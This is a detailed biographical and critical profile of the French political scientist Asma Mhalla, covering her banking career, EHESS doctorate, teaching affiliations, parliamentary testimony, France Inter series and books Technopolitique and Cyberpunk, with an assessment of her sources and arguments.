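# Asma Mhalla: career and public work of a French political scientist of technology

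## Education, banking and university posts

Asma Mhalla is a French-Tunisian political scientist and essayist who writes about artificial intelligence and the political power of Big Tech, the largest, mostly American, technology companies. People outside her field are most likely to come across her through her two books, *Technopolitique* (2024) and *Cyberpunk* (2025), or in the French media, where journalists ask her about Elon Musk, social networks or generative AI. Editors and conference organisers tend to introduce her by listing well-known universities, but her ties to them vary considerably in kind and length. She worked in banking until 2016, and all of these ties belong to her second career.

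### From Tunis to BNP Paribas

Much of the public account of Mhalla's youth and first career comes from an interview she gave to the French radio station RTL on 10 April 2024. RTL headlined it as the inspiring path of a "mediocre pupil" who became a political scientist. Her book *Technopolitique* had come out less than seven weeks earlier, so she was also presenting herself to a new public as an author. Nothing in the story is implausible, but she is the only source for her motives and impressions.

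Mhalla was born in 1984, according to a French defence ministry library's catalogue record for her book *Technopolitique* (2024). She went to school in Tunis at the Lycée Pierre-Mendès-France, which teaches the French national curriculum. She then went to France on a scholarship to attend a *classe préparatoire*, an intensive course, usually lasting two years, that prepares students for the entrance examinations of the *grandes écoles*. These are selective schools separate from the ordinary universities. Mhalla won a place at one of them, ESCP Business School, where she lived on a tight budget from further scholarships. Just before term began, an administrative problem left her with nowhere to stay, and she spent two nights on a public bench. She has said that this strengthened her resolve and that business studies did not interest her.

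After ESCP, she went into investment banking at BNP Paribas, the largest French bank. Her year of birth suggests that she graduated around 2007 or 2008, if she followed the usual timetable, and could have spent eight or nine years in banking. These figures are estimates, not taken from dated employment records. She speaks well of the job, saying that it gave her a structured way of working and that her colleagues valued her for her intellect. She remembers academic life less warmly, saying that she encountered strongly gendered attitudes and even racism there.

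Mhalla left banking in 2016, according to a June 2023 interview in the business magazine *Décideurs*. She then began to read about digital policy, particularly the work of Bernard Harcourt, an American legal scholar and critical theorist at Columbia University. Harcourt's best-known book on the subject, *Exposed* (2015), is about people who willingly hand over their personal data, often for pleasure, and the companies and intelligence agencies that rely on it. Mhalla published her first essay on digital policy in the *Huffington Post*, after which she and Harcourt began to work together.

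Harcourt has taught at both Columbia and EHESS (the École des hautes études en sciences sociales, the Paris graduate school of social sciences), and Mhalla's own biographies later mention both. Her contact with him may explain how a former banker with a business degree gained a footing at the two institutions, but the overlap is only suggestive.

### The doctorate

Mhalla has a doctorate from EHESS, which teaches mainly through research seminars and has no ordinary undergraduate programme. The title of her thesis begins "Nouvelles formes de pouvoir entre Big Tech et États" ("New forms of power between Big Tech and states").

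Mhalla most likely defended her doctoral thesis in 2023 or at the very start of 2024, but the date is uncertain because short biographies leave things out and organisers often reuse old ones. In 2023, the speaker page *Asma Mhalla* by Les Rencontres Économiques, an annual economics conference in Aix-en-Provence, described her research and teaching but did not mention a doctorate. A few months later, her French publisher's press sheet for a book due out on 23 February 2024, Seuil's *Technopolitique* (2024), described her as "docteure en études politiques" (doctor in political studies). By July 2024, a new speaker page by Les Rencontres Économiques, also titled *Asma Mhalla*, credited her with a PhD from EHESS.

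The sources also differ slightly on the discipline. Seuil's "political studies" is a label EHESS uses for a field that includes political theory, history and sociology. Mhalla's own profile, *Asma Mhalla*, on the newsletter platform Substack, uses "political science", which is the natural English translation, so the difference is probably only one of wording.

A French doctoral candidate works under a supervisor. At least two examiners, called *rapporteurs*, write reports on the thesis before a jury questions the candidate in public. The national register, theses.fr, normally lists the supervisor, the jury, the date and an abstract. Seuil, Les Rencontres Économiques and Mhalla's profile give none of these details, so it is unclear whether Harcourt had a formal role in the thesis or who examined it.

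The subject of her thesis is easier to make out. Les Rencontres Économiques' 2023 description of her research begins with new forms of power between states and technology giants, which is close to the thesis title. It also lists the governance of social networks, the geopolitics and ideology of AI, and technological sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it depends on. Polytechnique Insights' *Asma Mhalla*, an undated biography from the magazine of a group of engineering schools near Paris, adds power relations among the companies themselves. These descriptions suggest a study of how states and firms divide political authority between them, rather than an economist's study of market power or an engineer's study of the systems. They don't mention her method. A thesis with this title could be based on interviews with officials, company documents or political theory alone,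 and readers would need to judge each differently.

### Teaching and research posts

Mhalla's biographies mention Sciences Po, the Paris university of political and social sciences, more consistently than any other institution. It has a fairly small permanent faculty and several thousand part-time teachers, many of them civil servants, lawyers, journalists or executives who teach alongside their main job. Green European Journal wrote in a biography accompanying a November 2022 interview that she taught the implications of the digital economy for politics and geopolitics at both Sciences Po and École polytechnique. Souveraine Tech, a French interview series on digital sovereignty, described her Sciences Po teaching in nearly the same terms in *L'État n'est plus stratège depuis longtemps*. Neither source gives a course title or syllabus.

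The syllabus for *Techno-Politics*, a course in the 2022–23 catalogue of École polytechnique, a leading engineering school under the French ministry of the armed forces, is very probably Mhalla's. The course is an optional humanities class open to eight master's programmes, from cybersecurity to data science for business. It begins with the business model of the big platforms, which collect data on a large scale. Because each new user makes a network more useful to the others, a few firms tend to dominate the market. The course then covers the economic consequences, such as monopoly and the sale of personal data, and ends with the political ones, including information warfare, weakened state sovereignty and the shift of public debate to private networks. Its central idea is that technology companies act as geopolitical proxies for states, with the war in Ukraine as the example.

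The school lists no teacher in that entry, nor in the entry for the following year, also titled *Techno-Politics*. The evidence linking Mhalla to the course is therefore circumstantial, but it is good. The course ran in the years when other organisations described her as teaching this same subject there. Its title is almost the same as that of the book she published in February 2024, and one of its opening questions is how to describe "these new forms of power", which echoes the title of her thesis.

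The course carried 1.5 European credits, out of 60 for a full year of study. In 2024–25 it kept the same code, but nearly everything else changed. École Polytechnique's *Political Sciences x Internet Homo Politicus in a Technology Era* is a series of two-hour lectures that starts with the sociologist Max Weber and moves on to submarine cables, cloud computing and copyright. In one sample test question, students write to the prime minister, as a member of parliament, about Google's cables in French Polynesia. The entry again lists no teacher. Such a thorough rewrite is consistent with a change of teacher, though teachers also rewrite their own courses.

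Three other affiliations appeared in print only briefly. In 2022 Green European Journal described Mhalla as a visiting researcher at the Institut Mines-Télécom, a public group of engineering and management schools, and as an associate expert for the European Commission's research agency. In 2023 she was listed at "Columbia GC", short for Columbia Global Centers, Columbia University's network of outposts abroad, which includes one in Paris. Some organisers shortened this to "Columbia". In March 2023 she spoke on AI and power at the Collège de France, at a conference that her old employer's charitable foundation had helped to organise. Institut Louis Bachelier's *ILB Podcast* (2023) shows that the co-organiser introduced her as a professor at "Columbia", which would have suggested to listeners that she held a chair in New York.

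Her research base in France is the Laboratoire d'anthropologie politique (LAP), which EHESS runs jointly with the CNRS, the national research body. Political anthropology studies how people exercise, accept and resist power in practice, including outside the formal institutions of the state, so a thesis on companies that behave like governments fits within the field.

Mhalla's most recent post was at New York University (NYU). In August 2026 her American publisher, Seven Stories Press, described her on its author page, *Asma Mhalla*, as "currently a Research Fellow" there. By October her own profile used the past tense and a different title, with the wording "served as a Visiting Fellow at NYU in 2026". A visiting fellow is normally a guest for a semester or a year, while "research fellow" can also mean a salaried job. Mhalla's wording is the better guide because it is more recent and more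 modest. Neither she nor the publisher specifies which school or centre at NYU hosted her.

| Date | Source | Teaching | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Green European Journal | Sciences Po, École polytechnique | Visiting researcher, Institut Mines-Télécom |
| April 2023 | Institut Louis Bachelier | "Professor" at École polytechnique, Columbia, Sciences Po | – |
| 2023 | Les Rencontres Économiques | Columbia Global Centers, Sciences Po, École polytechnique | Member of LAP |
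| February 2024 | Seuil | Sciences Po, École polytechnique | "Chercheure" (researcher) at LAP |
| July 2024 | Les Rencontres Économiques | Sciences Po (affiliation) | – |
| August 2026 | Seven Stories Press | Sciences Po, École polytechnique | Researcher at LAP; research fellow, NYU |
| October 2026 | Mhalla | – | Visiting fellow, NYU, 2026 (ended) |

The NYU fellowship is the only post with two sources for 2026, and neither is independent, since one is her publisher, Seven Stories Press, and the other is Mhalla herself. Only Seven Stories Press lists LAP, Sciences Po and École polytechnique for that year. Its text looks partly old, because it describes her as writing for the *Huffington Post* and Medium about an "upcoming digital age", which sounds more like the start of her second career than the summer of 2026. She may well still teach at both schools, but a biography that may reuse old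 text is weak evidence of it. Neither 2026 biography mentions Columbia or the Institut Mines-Télécom.

### What the titles mean

French academic titles confuse outsiders, and sometimes the French. Some are civil service job grades but also have a loose everyday sense, so the same person can honestly be listed as a teacher, a lecturer, a professor and a researcher in four different programmes.

Most part-time teachers at a school like Sciences Po are *vacataires*. The school pays them by the hour for a particular course and has no obligation to them once it ends. They usually need a main occupation elsewhere, because the school wants people who know a field from working in it. They do not go through a competition for a permanent post and have no duty to do research.

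A *maître de conférences* at a public university is a permanent civil servant who teaches and does research, roughly an associate professor. Candidates normally need a doctorate, then a qualification in a discipline from a national committee of academics, before they can compete for a vacancy. Souveraine Tech called Mhalla "maître de conférences à Sciences Po", which would make her a tenured academic if the title were meant in this sense.

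Mhalla's title of *maître de conférences* at Sciences Po almost certainly does not refer to the tenured university post. Students there attend small seminars called *conférences de méthode*, and whoever leads one is customarily called its *maître de conférences*, even a banker or diplomat who teaches for two hours a week. None of her other biographies repeats the title, and a scholar who held the tenured post would be unlikely to leave it out. Her publisher, Seuil, had good reason to emphasize her credentials but wrote only that she "teaches" at Sciences Po and École polytechnique. Institut Louis Bachelier's description of her as a "professor" is even weaker evidence of a university rank. *Professeur* is the top grade in a French university, but in ordinary speech it means any teacher, and a translator can easily make the everyday word look like a rank in English.

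The term "researcher" needs the same care. The CNRS recruits its permanent researchers by national competition and employs them for life as civil servants. They start as *chargés de recherche*, and some are later promoted to *directeurs de recherche*. French institutions tend to state these ranks. When a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, heard the mathematician David Chavalarias on the dominance of Big Tech, it introduced him as a "directeur de recherche" at the CNRS and at an EHESS centre.

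Mhalla is an associate researcher (*chercheuse associée*) at LAP. An associate takes part in the unit's seminars and intellectual life and may sign work with its name, but does not hold a permanent post there and generally draws no salary from it. Young scholars often take the status while they look for a job. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Antoine Garrault, a political scientist of the Middle East, lists his position as an associate researcher separately from his qualification to apply for posts as *maître de conférences*. Associate status does not confer that qualification. Seuil's description of Mhalla as a "chercheure" at "EHESS/CNRS" is defensible, but the CNRS does not employ her.

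## Advice and testimony to public institutions

In its press sheet for *Technopolitique*, Seuil said that Mhalla advises institutions on their technology policy, but did not name any of them. This could mean that she has spoken at public hearings, that she holds a named seat or expert post, or that officials consult her privately, paid or unpaid. A witness gives her views at a single hearing and has no mandate, while a member of an advisory council is officially appointed and usually contributes to its reports. Private advice may carry more weight than either, but outsiders can rarely check it.

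Mhalla's testimony is the best documented part of her work with public institutions. She has testified at a minimum of three public hearings: before the culture and education committee of the Assemblée nationale on 7 December 2022, before its foreign affairs committee on 15 May 2024, and before a City of Paris panel on AI and information on 28 May 2024. All three bodies published minutes.

The only evidence for a formal role is the "associate expert" title in her Green European Journal biography. The agency it refers to is most likely the European Research Executive Agency, which manages research grants for the European Commission. According to the agency's *Become an evaluator of EU research projects*, its outside experts normally score funding proposals and check on funded projects, under contracts lasting two days to two weeks, occasionally up to 30 days. The agency wants people who know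 about disinformation, digital governance and AI, so Mhalla would have been a natural candidate.

An expert of this kind helps decide which researchers get money, which is not the same as advising the Commission on its laws. Some experts also give advice. Fraile Ramos (2025), in *How to become an evaluator for Horizon Europe*, a Commission presentation, listed "opinions and advice on specific issues" among their possible tasks. Neither he nor the agency uses the title "associate expert", so it is unclear what Mhalla did. According to the European Commission's *The use of experts to evaluate tenders*, the Commission has published yearly lists of experts for its research programme without specifying who worked on which proposal, so a list could confirm that she had a contract but not what she worked on.

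The Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, France's national advisory council on AI and digital affairs, does not list Mhalla among its members. Those listed include the AI researcher François Chollet and several members of parliament.

Mhalla told the foreign affairs committee in 2024 that she had worked on a number of projects in Africa, some of them technological, and had seen few French companies bid for smart-city contracts there. That sounds like private consultancy, though she named no client. Seuil's claim is plausible, but readers can judge only the advice she has given in public.

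### The hearing of December 2022

The Assemblée nationale's culture committee heard Mhalla and Gilles Babinet, co-chair of the Conseil national du numérique, the advisory council at the time, as part of a series of hearings on the right to information in the digital world. Elon Musk had bought Twitter about six weeks earlier, and the European Parliament had approved the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms, in July. The committee's chair, Isabelle Rauch, asked whether the new law would be enough. The *Compte rendu Commission des affaires culturelles et de l'éducation* (2022) contains the minutes of the session.

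The minister Jean-Yves Le Drian had asked whether the digital economy had changed the scale or the nature of the problem of Russian interference in the 2017 French presidential election. Mhalla started from this question and applied it to social networks, asking whether they amplify democratic life or have become undemocratic in themselves.

Mhalla answered that social networks have become undemocratic. The networks French people use are American, she reasoned, and American political thought treats democracy as a market in which ideas compete, and expects public debate to emerge from that competition. This only works if the competition is "pure and perfect", an economists' term she used for a market where no seller is strong enough to tilt the outcome. But the networks make their money from attention, so their recommendation systems push some content to huge audiences and leave the rest almost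 unseen. In her account, ideas therefore never compete on equal terms, and the networks don't meet the condition on which their justification depends.

The argument is neat because it holds American companies to an American standard, but its last step is weaker. A market of ideas can be unfair without being undemocratic, and newspaper editors also decide what their readers see, yet people don't usually call the press undemocratic by nature. Mhalla would need to show that ranking posts for attention damages debate more than editing does, and she gave the deputies no figures on this. By May 2024 she was more cautious. In the minutes of the Paris hearing, Ville de Paris' *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024), she described the technology companies as amplifying a democratic malaise that they had not created, which is closer to describing a change of scale.

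She then turned to hybrid war, in which a state combines military force with cyberattacks and propaganda to target politicians, the army and civilians together. It is permanent, falls in a grey zone between war and peace, and is meant to set those groups against each other. False news stories are only a small part of it. Drawing on a report by Irsem, the French defence ministry's strategic research institute, Mhalla described how a campaign develops. The attackers study the target society closely and build narratives to suit it. They take real information out of context and send it to people they have identified as vulnerable, on small networks such as Rumble. It then spreads to mainstream networks and eventually to traditional media, where even journalists who debunk the story give it more visibility.

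Mhalla also saw an imbalance between open and closed countries. China, Iran and Russia have been closing off their parts of the internet, a fragmentation often called the "splinternet", while continuing to run operations against democracies that stay open.

This is why she considered the DSA necessary but insufficient. A continent that does not make its own platforms can at least write rules for other people's, which she called a defensive form of sovereignty. But moderators make mistakes, and there is far too much content for humans to review, so algorithms have to do much of the moderation. For Mhalla, this amounts to automating the state and the justice system, because a company's software decides millions of times whether someone's words break the law, which is normally a judge's job. The DSA partly addresses this concern by entitling users who complain about a removal to a decision that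 is not purely automated, but most people never complain, so the software's decision stands.

In Paris she also objected that a post can go viral within minutes, while an investigation takes months at best. She therefore thought the DSA came too late as a way to stop disinformation, though it was right as a signal to foreign companies that they must follow European rules in Europe. She was more interested in an American debate about treating platforms as "common carriers", like telephone companies, which have to serve everyone, but she admitted that the idea would be hard to transfer to Europe. It is also hard to reconcile with her other concerns, because a company that must carry everyone's messages has less freedom to remove propaganda.

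### Babinet's replies and the deputies' questions

Babinet agreed that this was a change in kind, and spoke of a new relationship to truth and knowledge. He did not accept that the liberal idea of a market was at fault, pointing out that Adam Smith and Alexis de Tocqueville had warned against unchecked economic power and wanted strong regulators. He also spread the blame more widely than Mhalla did, arguing that television channels that depend on advertising chase traffic much as platforms do.

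Babinet disagreed with Mhalla most sharply about closed regimes. He thought that authoritarian governments generally lose by controlling information, and that control is often more dangerous than openness. His example was China, where he said that messages against the need for vaccination had led to a 40% fall in industrial production. He gave no source, and the figure is far larger than any fall in China's official statistics. His general point doesn't depend on the figure, because a government that silences bad news may itself learn of it too late. The imbalance Mhalla described could still be real, because a regime can harm its neighbours and itself at the same time.

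Babinet called the DSA and its companion law on competition, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a major advance because they impose duties on platforms before any harm occurs. He wanted users to share in moderation, as they do on Wikipedia. His main complaint was that the fines were too small. He said that the maximum DSA fine had come down from 10% to 6% of turnover, and that the technology giants' share prices recover within a day after a fine. He thought only fines worth several months of revenue would change the companies' behaviour.

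The deputy Ségolène Amiot, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, understood Mhalla to think that the existing tools could not work, and asked what she would propose. Mhalla replied that she had said only that laws were not enough by themselves, not that the tools did not work. She also disagreed that the internet was lawless. She said France already had its press law of 1881 and its criminal code, but lacked the staff and technical means to enforce them. She was also concerned that too many bodies were working separately, among them the broadcasting and digital regulator Arcom, the foreign ministry and Viginum, the state service that tracks foreign digital interference. She wanted them to coordinate and to tell the public more about the operations they uncover.

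When several deputies asked about education, Mhalla pointed to Finland and Canada. She wanted media education for adults as well as schoolchildren, since the people who spread conspiracy theories are not usually teenagers. She thought history, philosophy and geopolitics would do more than mainly technical teaching to help people make sense of what they read.

Émile Meunier, a Green councillor, pressed her on a similar point in Paris in 2024. She had just argued that disinformation was a systemic problem and that blaming individuals was useless, yet, he said, her remedy was to train individuals. Mhalla replied that citizens are the targets of these campaigns, so every policy has to include them, then turned to the prospects for international agreements on AI. Meunier's criticism was fair, since she did not return to the common-carrier idea, the closest she had come to a systemic remedy.

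Mhalla's assessment of American politics has proved only partly right. She told the deputies in 2022 that the United States was an unstable ally on which Europe should not count. She also said that Musk and part of the Californian technology elite were moving towards the alt-right and preparing for a time after Trump, with Ron DeSantis as their candidate. Musk did help DeSantis launch his campaign in 2023, but he backed Trump the following year.

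### Technological sovereignty

Mhalla prefers "technological sovereignty" to "digital sovereignty" because it covers more. She told the culture committee that cyberspace has three layers: physical infrastructure, information systems and protocols, and a layer of meaning, where people use social networks and produce data. Europe is weak in all three. She considers complete independence a fantasy, since no country makes everything it needs, and thinks the realistic aim is to be strong enough in a few areas to bargain with others. She and Babinet disagreed here too. He wanted Europe to grow its own big platforms and attract seven or eight advanced chip factories, while she advised against copying other countries' giants and favoured specialising in niches.

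Mhalla also discussed Europe's position between the United States and China in an interview with Edouard Gaudot, published in Green European Journal three weeks before the hearing. The interview covered Europe's attempt to assert itself through regulation, by enforcing its own norms and protecting its citizens' data.

She had set out the industrial side in more detail in her interview with Souveraine Tech. The interview is undated but probably took place between autumn 2021, when Facebook renamed itself Meta, and summer 2022, because she refers to the DSA and DMA as still in progress and to metaverses as new. She was harsher about the European laws than she would later be in parliament, calling them symbolic victories that left Europe a market of consumers.

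Her plan was a "mixed" model. In the short term, France would work with Big Tech on projects of general interest and use them to acquire technology and skills over 20 to 30 years, somewhat as China did. Meanwhile it would protect its strategic assets, keep core state functions out of foreign hands and bring its data under control. Public money would go to a few fields where France has an advantage, such as space, biotech, transport and advanced robotics. She complained that the state was spreading funds thinly across start-ups according to buzzwords, and wanted to redirect the €1.2 billion already set aside for them to deep tech, meaning companies built on scientific research. She also wanted to change competition law, which she blamed for preventing the creation of large French and European groups. Her support for such groups is hard to reconcile with the preference for niches that she later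 expressed in parliament.

The comparison with China is the weak part of the plan. China could demand technology from foreign companies because they badly wanted access to its market and often had to take a local partner to get it. France has a much smaller market and shares its trade policy with the rest of the EU. Mhalla also said that no law prevents France from shutting out a foreign service, as Russia had done with Twitter. EU law does restrict this, since a member state normally needs specific grounds to act against an online service based in another member state, and many American platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

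In 2024 she still argued for selective cooperation. The minutes of her second parliamentary hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2024), record her calling France "more or less" irrelevant in AI and its innovation system unreadable. She supported the values behind the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, but expected its machinery to become heavy and bureaucratic. She said France should identify where its interests converge with those of the American companies and keep sovereignty over at least its most sensitive and secret data. Two weeks later in Paris, she declared more bluntly that technological self-sufficiency was dead. She cited Mistral, the French AI company, whose founders had trained at American firms and which runs its models on American cloud services.

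Charles Thibout, a political scientist writing a thesis on Google and the state, spoke alongside Mhalla at the parliamentary hearing and doubted that such cooperation would survive a crisis. Mhalla had mentioned a new Google cloud service that a customer could disconnect completely if France and the United States fell out. Thibout could not imagine the big American companies defying Washington for long. He recalled that in 2018 Google withdrew from a Pentagon drone contract under pressure from its staff and, in the same month, signed an AI partnership with a Beijing university linked to the Chinese military. American defence chiefs came close to accusing the company of treason, and American technology companies then began to pull back from China. A disconnected cloud would answer part of his objection, because it could keep running even if Google stopped cooperating, but it would still need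 updates and security fixes from Google.

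## Radio, press and books

Mhalla was writing for the press and giving interviews before the deputies first heard her in December 2022. She began with her *Huffington Post* essay, some time after she left the bank. Seven Stories Press' *Cyberpunk*, a web page for the coming English edition of her second book, lists her as also writing for *Le Monde* and on the blogging site Medium. It gives no titles or dates for these articles, so it is hard to tell whether she contributed regularly or occasionally.

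The three outlets also differ in how selective they are. *Le Monde* turns down most of the opinion pieces it receives, whereas the French *Huffington Post* for years ran many posts by outside contributors, and anyone can publish on Medium. Mhalla also has an author profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, which normally means she has published at least one article there.

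### Ukraine, Twitter and ChatGPT

Her earliest firmly dated interview is about the war in Ukraine. TV5 Monde, the international French-language channel, published it on 9 March 2022, 13 days after the Russian invasion, and quoted her in the headline as saying that Ukraine had won the information war. It was early to name a winner, and the claim is hard to reconcile with her description of hybrid war to the deputies nine months later as permanent. She may have meant only the contest for Western sympathy, which Ukraine was clearly winning at the time.

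Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022. Mhalla's interview with Green European Journal came out in November, and the parliamentary hearing followed in December. OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before that hearing, and by March 2023 she was speaking about AI and power at the Collège de France. Within nine months, war, social networks and AI had all become urgent subjects for editors, who usually give them to different specialists. Mhalla could talk about all three, which probably explains her rise better than any single event does.

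### CyberPouvoirs

In the summer of 2023, Mhalla got her own programme, *CyberPouvoirs* ("Cyberpowers"), at 9 a.m. on Saturdays on France Inter, the main public talk station and the most popular radio station in France. The station unveiled its summer schedule on 7 June, according to a trade press report, Satellifacts' *France Inter* (2023). In its press kit, France Inter (2023) listed the series among the new programmes for a season running from 1 July to 27 August. That period had nine Saturdays, enough for nine hour-long episodes, but the station did not announce a number.

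The series used major technology stories from recent news to raise larger questions about power. France Inter listed subjects much like those that had made Mhalla known, including the war in Ukraine, AI, social networks and the geopolitical role of Big Tech. It also listed the rivalry between the United States and China, the return to space and the combat of the future. The series' central question was who would dominate the world at the start of the 21st century. Adèle Van Reeth, the station's director, promised listeners gripping true stories.

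Seuil credits Mhalla with having "produced and presented" the series. At Radio France, the public broadcaster that runs France Inter, a *producteur* devises a programme and answers for its content, rather than financing it. Mhalla therefore largely decided which stories to cover and how to interpret them. Her first book appears to return to many of the same subjects. The table of contents of its Italian translation, *TECNOPOLITICA*, lists sections on Musk, social networks, semiconductors and AI on the battlefield. Seuil published the French original six months after the series ended, so she probably worked on both at around the same time.

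Seuil also called the programme "très remarquée" ("much noticed"), but gave no audience figure. It had a good slot, which the philosopher Charles Pépin filled on weekdays with a programme then in its third season. But *CyberPouvoirs* had no scheduled repeat, unlike the series about the actor Jean-Paul Belmondo that followed it at 10 a.m. It also seems to have run for only one season, since Seuil still described it the next February as a programme of summer 2023.

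### Technopolitique

Seuil released *Technopolitique*, a 288-page book priced at €19.90, on 23 February 2024. The publisher classed it as a *document*, the French book trade's term for non-fiction on current affairs. It covers the same subject as Mhalla's thesis, but Seuil marketed it to general readers.

The launch brought her coverage in outlets with several different audiences in less than eight weeks. The women's magazine *Madame Figaro* ran an interview on 19 February in which she argued that Musk was a major geopolitical actor, not a clown. On 2 March, the Belgian business daily *L'Echo* published the claim that technology was militarising democracies. She appeared on France Inter on 26 March, partly to discuss how people use screens, then in the business paper *La Tribune* on 3 April and on RTL a week later. The foreign-policy review *Politique Internationale* also interviewed her,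 in its *Du bon usage de la technologie*, about the "technological shock" of the 21st century. The interview is undated, but Seuil used the same phrase to promote the book, so it may well belong to the same round of publicity.

Her two hearings in May 2024 followed soon after. The book may have helped bring them about, since wide press coverage makes a witness easier to find, but the deputies had already heard her once before it came out.

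Points published the paperback on 19 September 2025. The Italian publisher add editore published *Tecnopolitica*, translated by Chiara Bongiovanni, the same year.

### Cyberpunk

Seuil published Mhalla's *Cyberpunk*, subtitled *Le nouveau système totalitaire* ("The new totalitarian system"), in September 2025, the same month the paperback of her previous book came out.

The book appears to have sold very well. Seven Stories Press puts French sales at more than 50,000 copies, on a page that was online in August 2026, less than a year after publication. Most political essays in France sell a few thousand copies at best. However, the figure comes only from the publisher's advertising. The Penguin Random House and Apple Books pages for *Cyberpunk* repeat it, but they copy the publisher's description word for word. It is also unclear whether the figure counts copies bought by readers or copies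 shipped to bookshops, some of which are returned unsold.

On 2 March 2026, Mhalla's *Cyberpunk* won the Prix de la Contre-Allée, worth €5,000. She won an absolute majority of the jury's votes in the second round, according to the Institut histoire et lumières de la pensée's announcement, *Asma Mhalla, prix de la Contre-Allée 2026* (2026). The 2025 award was only the prize's fourth. Élisabeth Roudinesco, a historian of psychoanalysis, chaired the jury of nine, which included the historian Benjamin Stora and the sociologist Gisèle Sapiro. The jurors came from the literary and intellectual world rather than from computing or technology policy, so the award is better evidence of Mhalla's standing as an essayist than of her technical accuracy.

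One juror, Olivier Bétourné, who founded the institute with Roudinesco, ran Mhalla's publisher, Seuil, from 2010 to 2018. He had left years before either of her books came out, and the previous winner was a Gallimard book on the persecution of Jews in occupied Paris, so these two awards show no pattern of favouring Seuil.

Simon Pare's English translation of her second book is due on 9 March 2027, with the subtitle *The New Totalitarianism*. Apple Books gives its length as 192 pages. There is no sign of an English edition of her first book, *Technopolitique*.

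Other translations have appeared more quickly. Apple Books also lists a 2026 *Ciberpunk*, the usual spelling in Spanish and Portuguese, and a 2026 *Cyberpunk* separate from the French and English editions. A third 2026 title, *Resistere ai tempi oscuri* ("Resisting in dark times"), is Italian and matches neither of her French books. The listing does not show whether it is a retitled translation or a separate text.

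Journalists abroad have also written about *Cyberpunk*. On 17 July 2026, the Slovenian weekly *Mladina* published "Možgani na povodcu" ("Brains on a leash"), which presented the book as a warning about technological fascism. Its writer, Tobias Becker, could not quite decide whether the book was a great success or complete nonsense. He gave the book's title in Slovenian, but this does not prove that a Slovenian edition exists, because reviewers often translate foreign titles.

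### BigState

Mhalla's next major work, *BigState*, has almost certainly not come out yet. The main evidence is her page at her literary agency, Susanna Lea Associates, which describes it as a history of power and of the end of the modern state but gives no publisher or date. *BigState* is probably a book, since a literary agency would have little reason to promote anything else, but the agency does not call it one. Apple Books does not list it among her titles.

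The agency adds that she developed much of the work in New York, drawing on Thomas Hobbes, Hannah Arendt and the French political thinker Raymond Aron. This fits her 2026 fellowship at New York University and suggests that the project is recent and that she may still be writing it. Agents often describe a work this way while they offer it to publishers, or before a publisher announces it.

The name "BigState" can cause confusion because the idea is older than the project. "Big State" already appears in the chapter headings of *Technopolitique*, and according to Seven Stories Press, her two published books develop the concept. In an interview or a biography, "BigState" is therefore more likely to refer to the concept than to the new work.

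### From technology specialist to political theorist

Organisations have changed how they introduce Mhalla over about five years. Early on, both Souveraine Tech and Green European Journal gave her subject as the digital economy. By the summer of 2023, France Inter was calling her a specialist in the political and geopolitical issues of technology. Seuil added AI to that description in 2024.

After that, the French media usually called her a *politologue* (political scientist). RTL used the term in its April 2024 headline. According to Anghami's podcast listing *La tech est (vraiment) devenue politique*, TED en Français introduced her as a "politologue et essayiste" for an episode on "technofascism", but still gave her speciality as the geopolitics of digital technology.

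In 2026 some of her biographies stopped mentioning technology. Her Substack profile describes Mhalla as a "political theorist" who studies the shift of power and democracy in this century. The agency calls her a "political theorist and essayist" who works on power. Neither text mentions AI, platforms or Big Tech. Seven Stories Press still calls her an expert in "Tech Politics". The newer wording is strongest where she or her agent is most likely to have chosen it.

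The change is partly one of language. "Political theorist" is an English label for someone who works on ideas such as sovereignty and freedom, often through authors like Hobbes and Arendt. In French, Mhalla still calls herself a *politiste*, another word for a political scientist. But the new label also fits how she describes her work. While her publisher was marketing her as a specialist, she wrote in the introduction to *Technopolitique* that the book was a political and necessarily subjective vision, not an expert's technical study. A theorist can write about the state, war or nationalism without first showing a link to technology, though readers then have to judge her on her arguments more than on specialist knowledge.

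By the autumn of 2026 she was using that freedom. Her newsletter, *Dangerous Ideas*, had more than 2,800 subscribers, a small number compared with the reported sales of *Cyberpunk*. In her essay of 20 September, *WHAT IF THE FUTURE DOES NOT NEED YOU ?* (Mhalla, 2026), she wrote that she was in the middle of a European tour. Audiences in Madrid, Milan and Brussels had asked her about AI, the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni and the German far-right party AfD, sometimes within the same hour. She added that until then she had spoken in public only on subjects where she felt she had the standing. That claim is slightly overstated, since she had already given the deputies a forecast about the Republican succession to Trump in 2022.

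The essay connects two events from that month. On 6 September the AfD won 43.8% of the vote in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. Three days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and published a warning about advanced AI that spread widely. Mhalla thought both events drew on the same private fear of having no place in the world to come, though she did not claim that AI makes people vote for the far right. In her view, globalisation had brought this fear to industrial workers, and AI was now bringing it to educated people who write, code or translate for a living. She said she was no data scientist and had no idea whether AI might wipe out humanity.

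Mhalla's evidence for a shared fear is thin. She cited an Edelman survey in which only 6% of French respondents expected the next generation to be better off, the lowest share in 28 countries or territories. This shows deep pessimism, but not that people who worry about AI also tend to support nationalist parties. The AfD was also already polling at around 40% in Saxony-Anhalt a year earlier, long before Coxon resigned. That doesn't refute Mhalla's argument, because she traces the fear back through decades of industrial decline, but it means the events of September add rather little to her case.

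## What her books argue and how specialists judge them

In the introduction to her first book, *Technopolitique*, Mhalla writes that the word "technopolitics" appeared in English around 2010 and at first described citizens using digital tools, especially social networks, to organise politically. She uses it more broadly, for the study of the large political and ideological systems that form around technology, and wants this study to combine economics, law, philosophy, history and international relations. Her date is too late, because the historian Gabrielle Hecht used the word in 1998 in *The Radiance of France*, a book about French nuclear power, for the practice of designing or using technology to achieve political goals. The mistake doesn't damage Mhalla's argument, but it is surprising in a book that calls for a new field of study.

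### Big Tech, BigState and the Leviathan

In her interview with Politique Internationale, Mhalla called the Big Tech companies "hybrid players" because they now act in politics, diplomacy and war, and supply services on which the state depends. One of her examples is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who travelled the world in 2023 to promote ChatGPT on what she described as a diplomatic tour. She was not referring to the companies' much earlier expansion from technology into health, the media and telecommunications.

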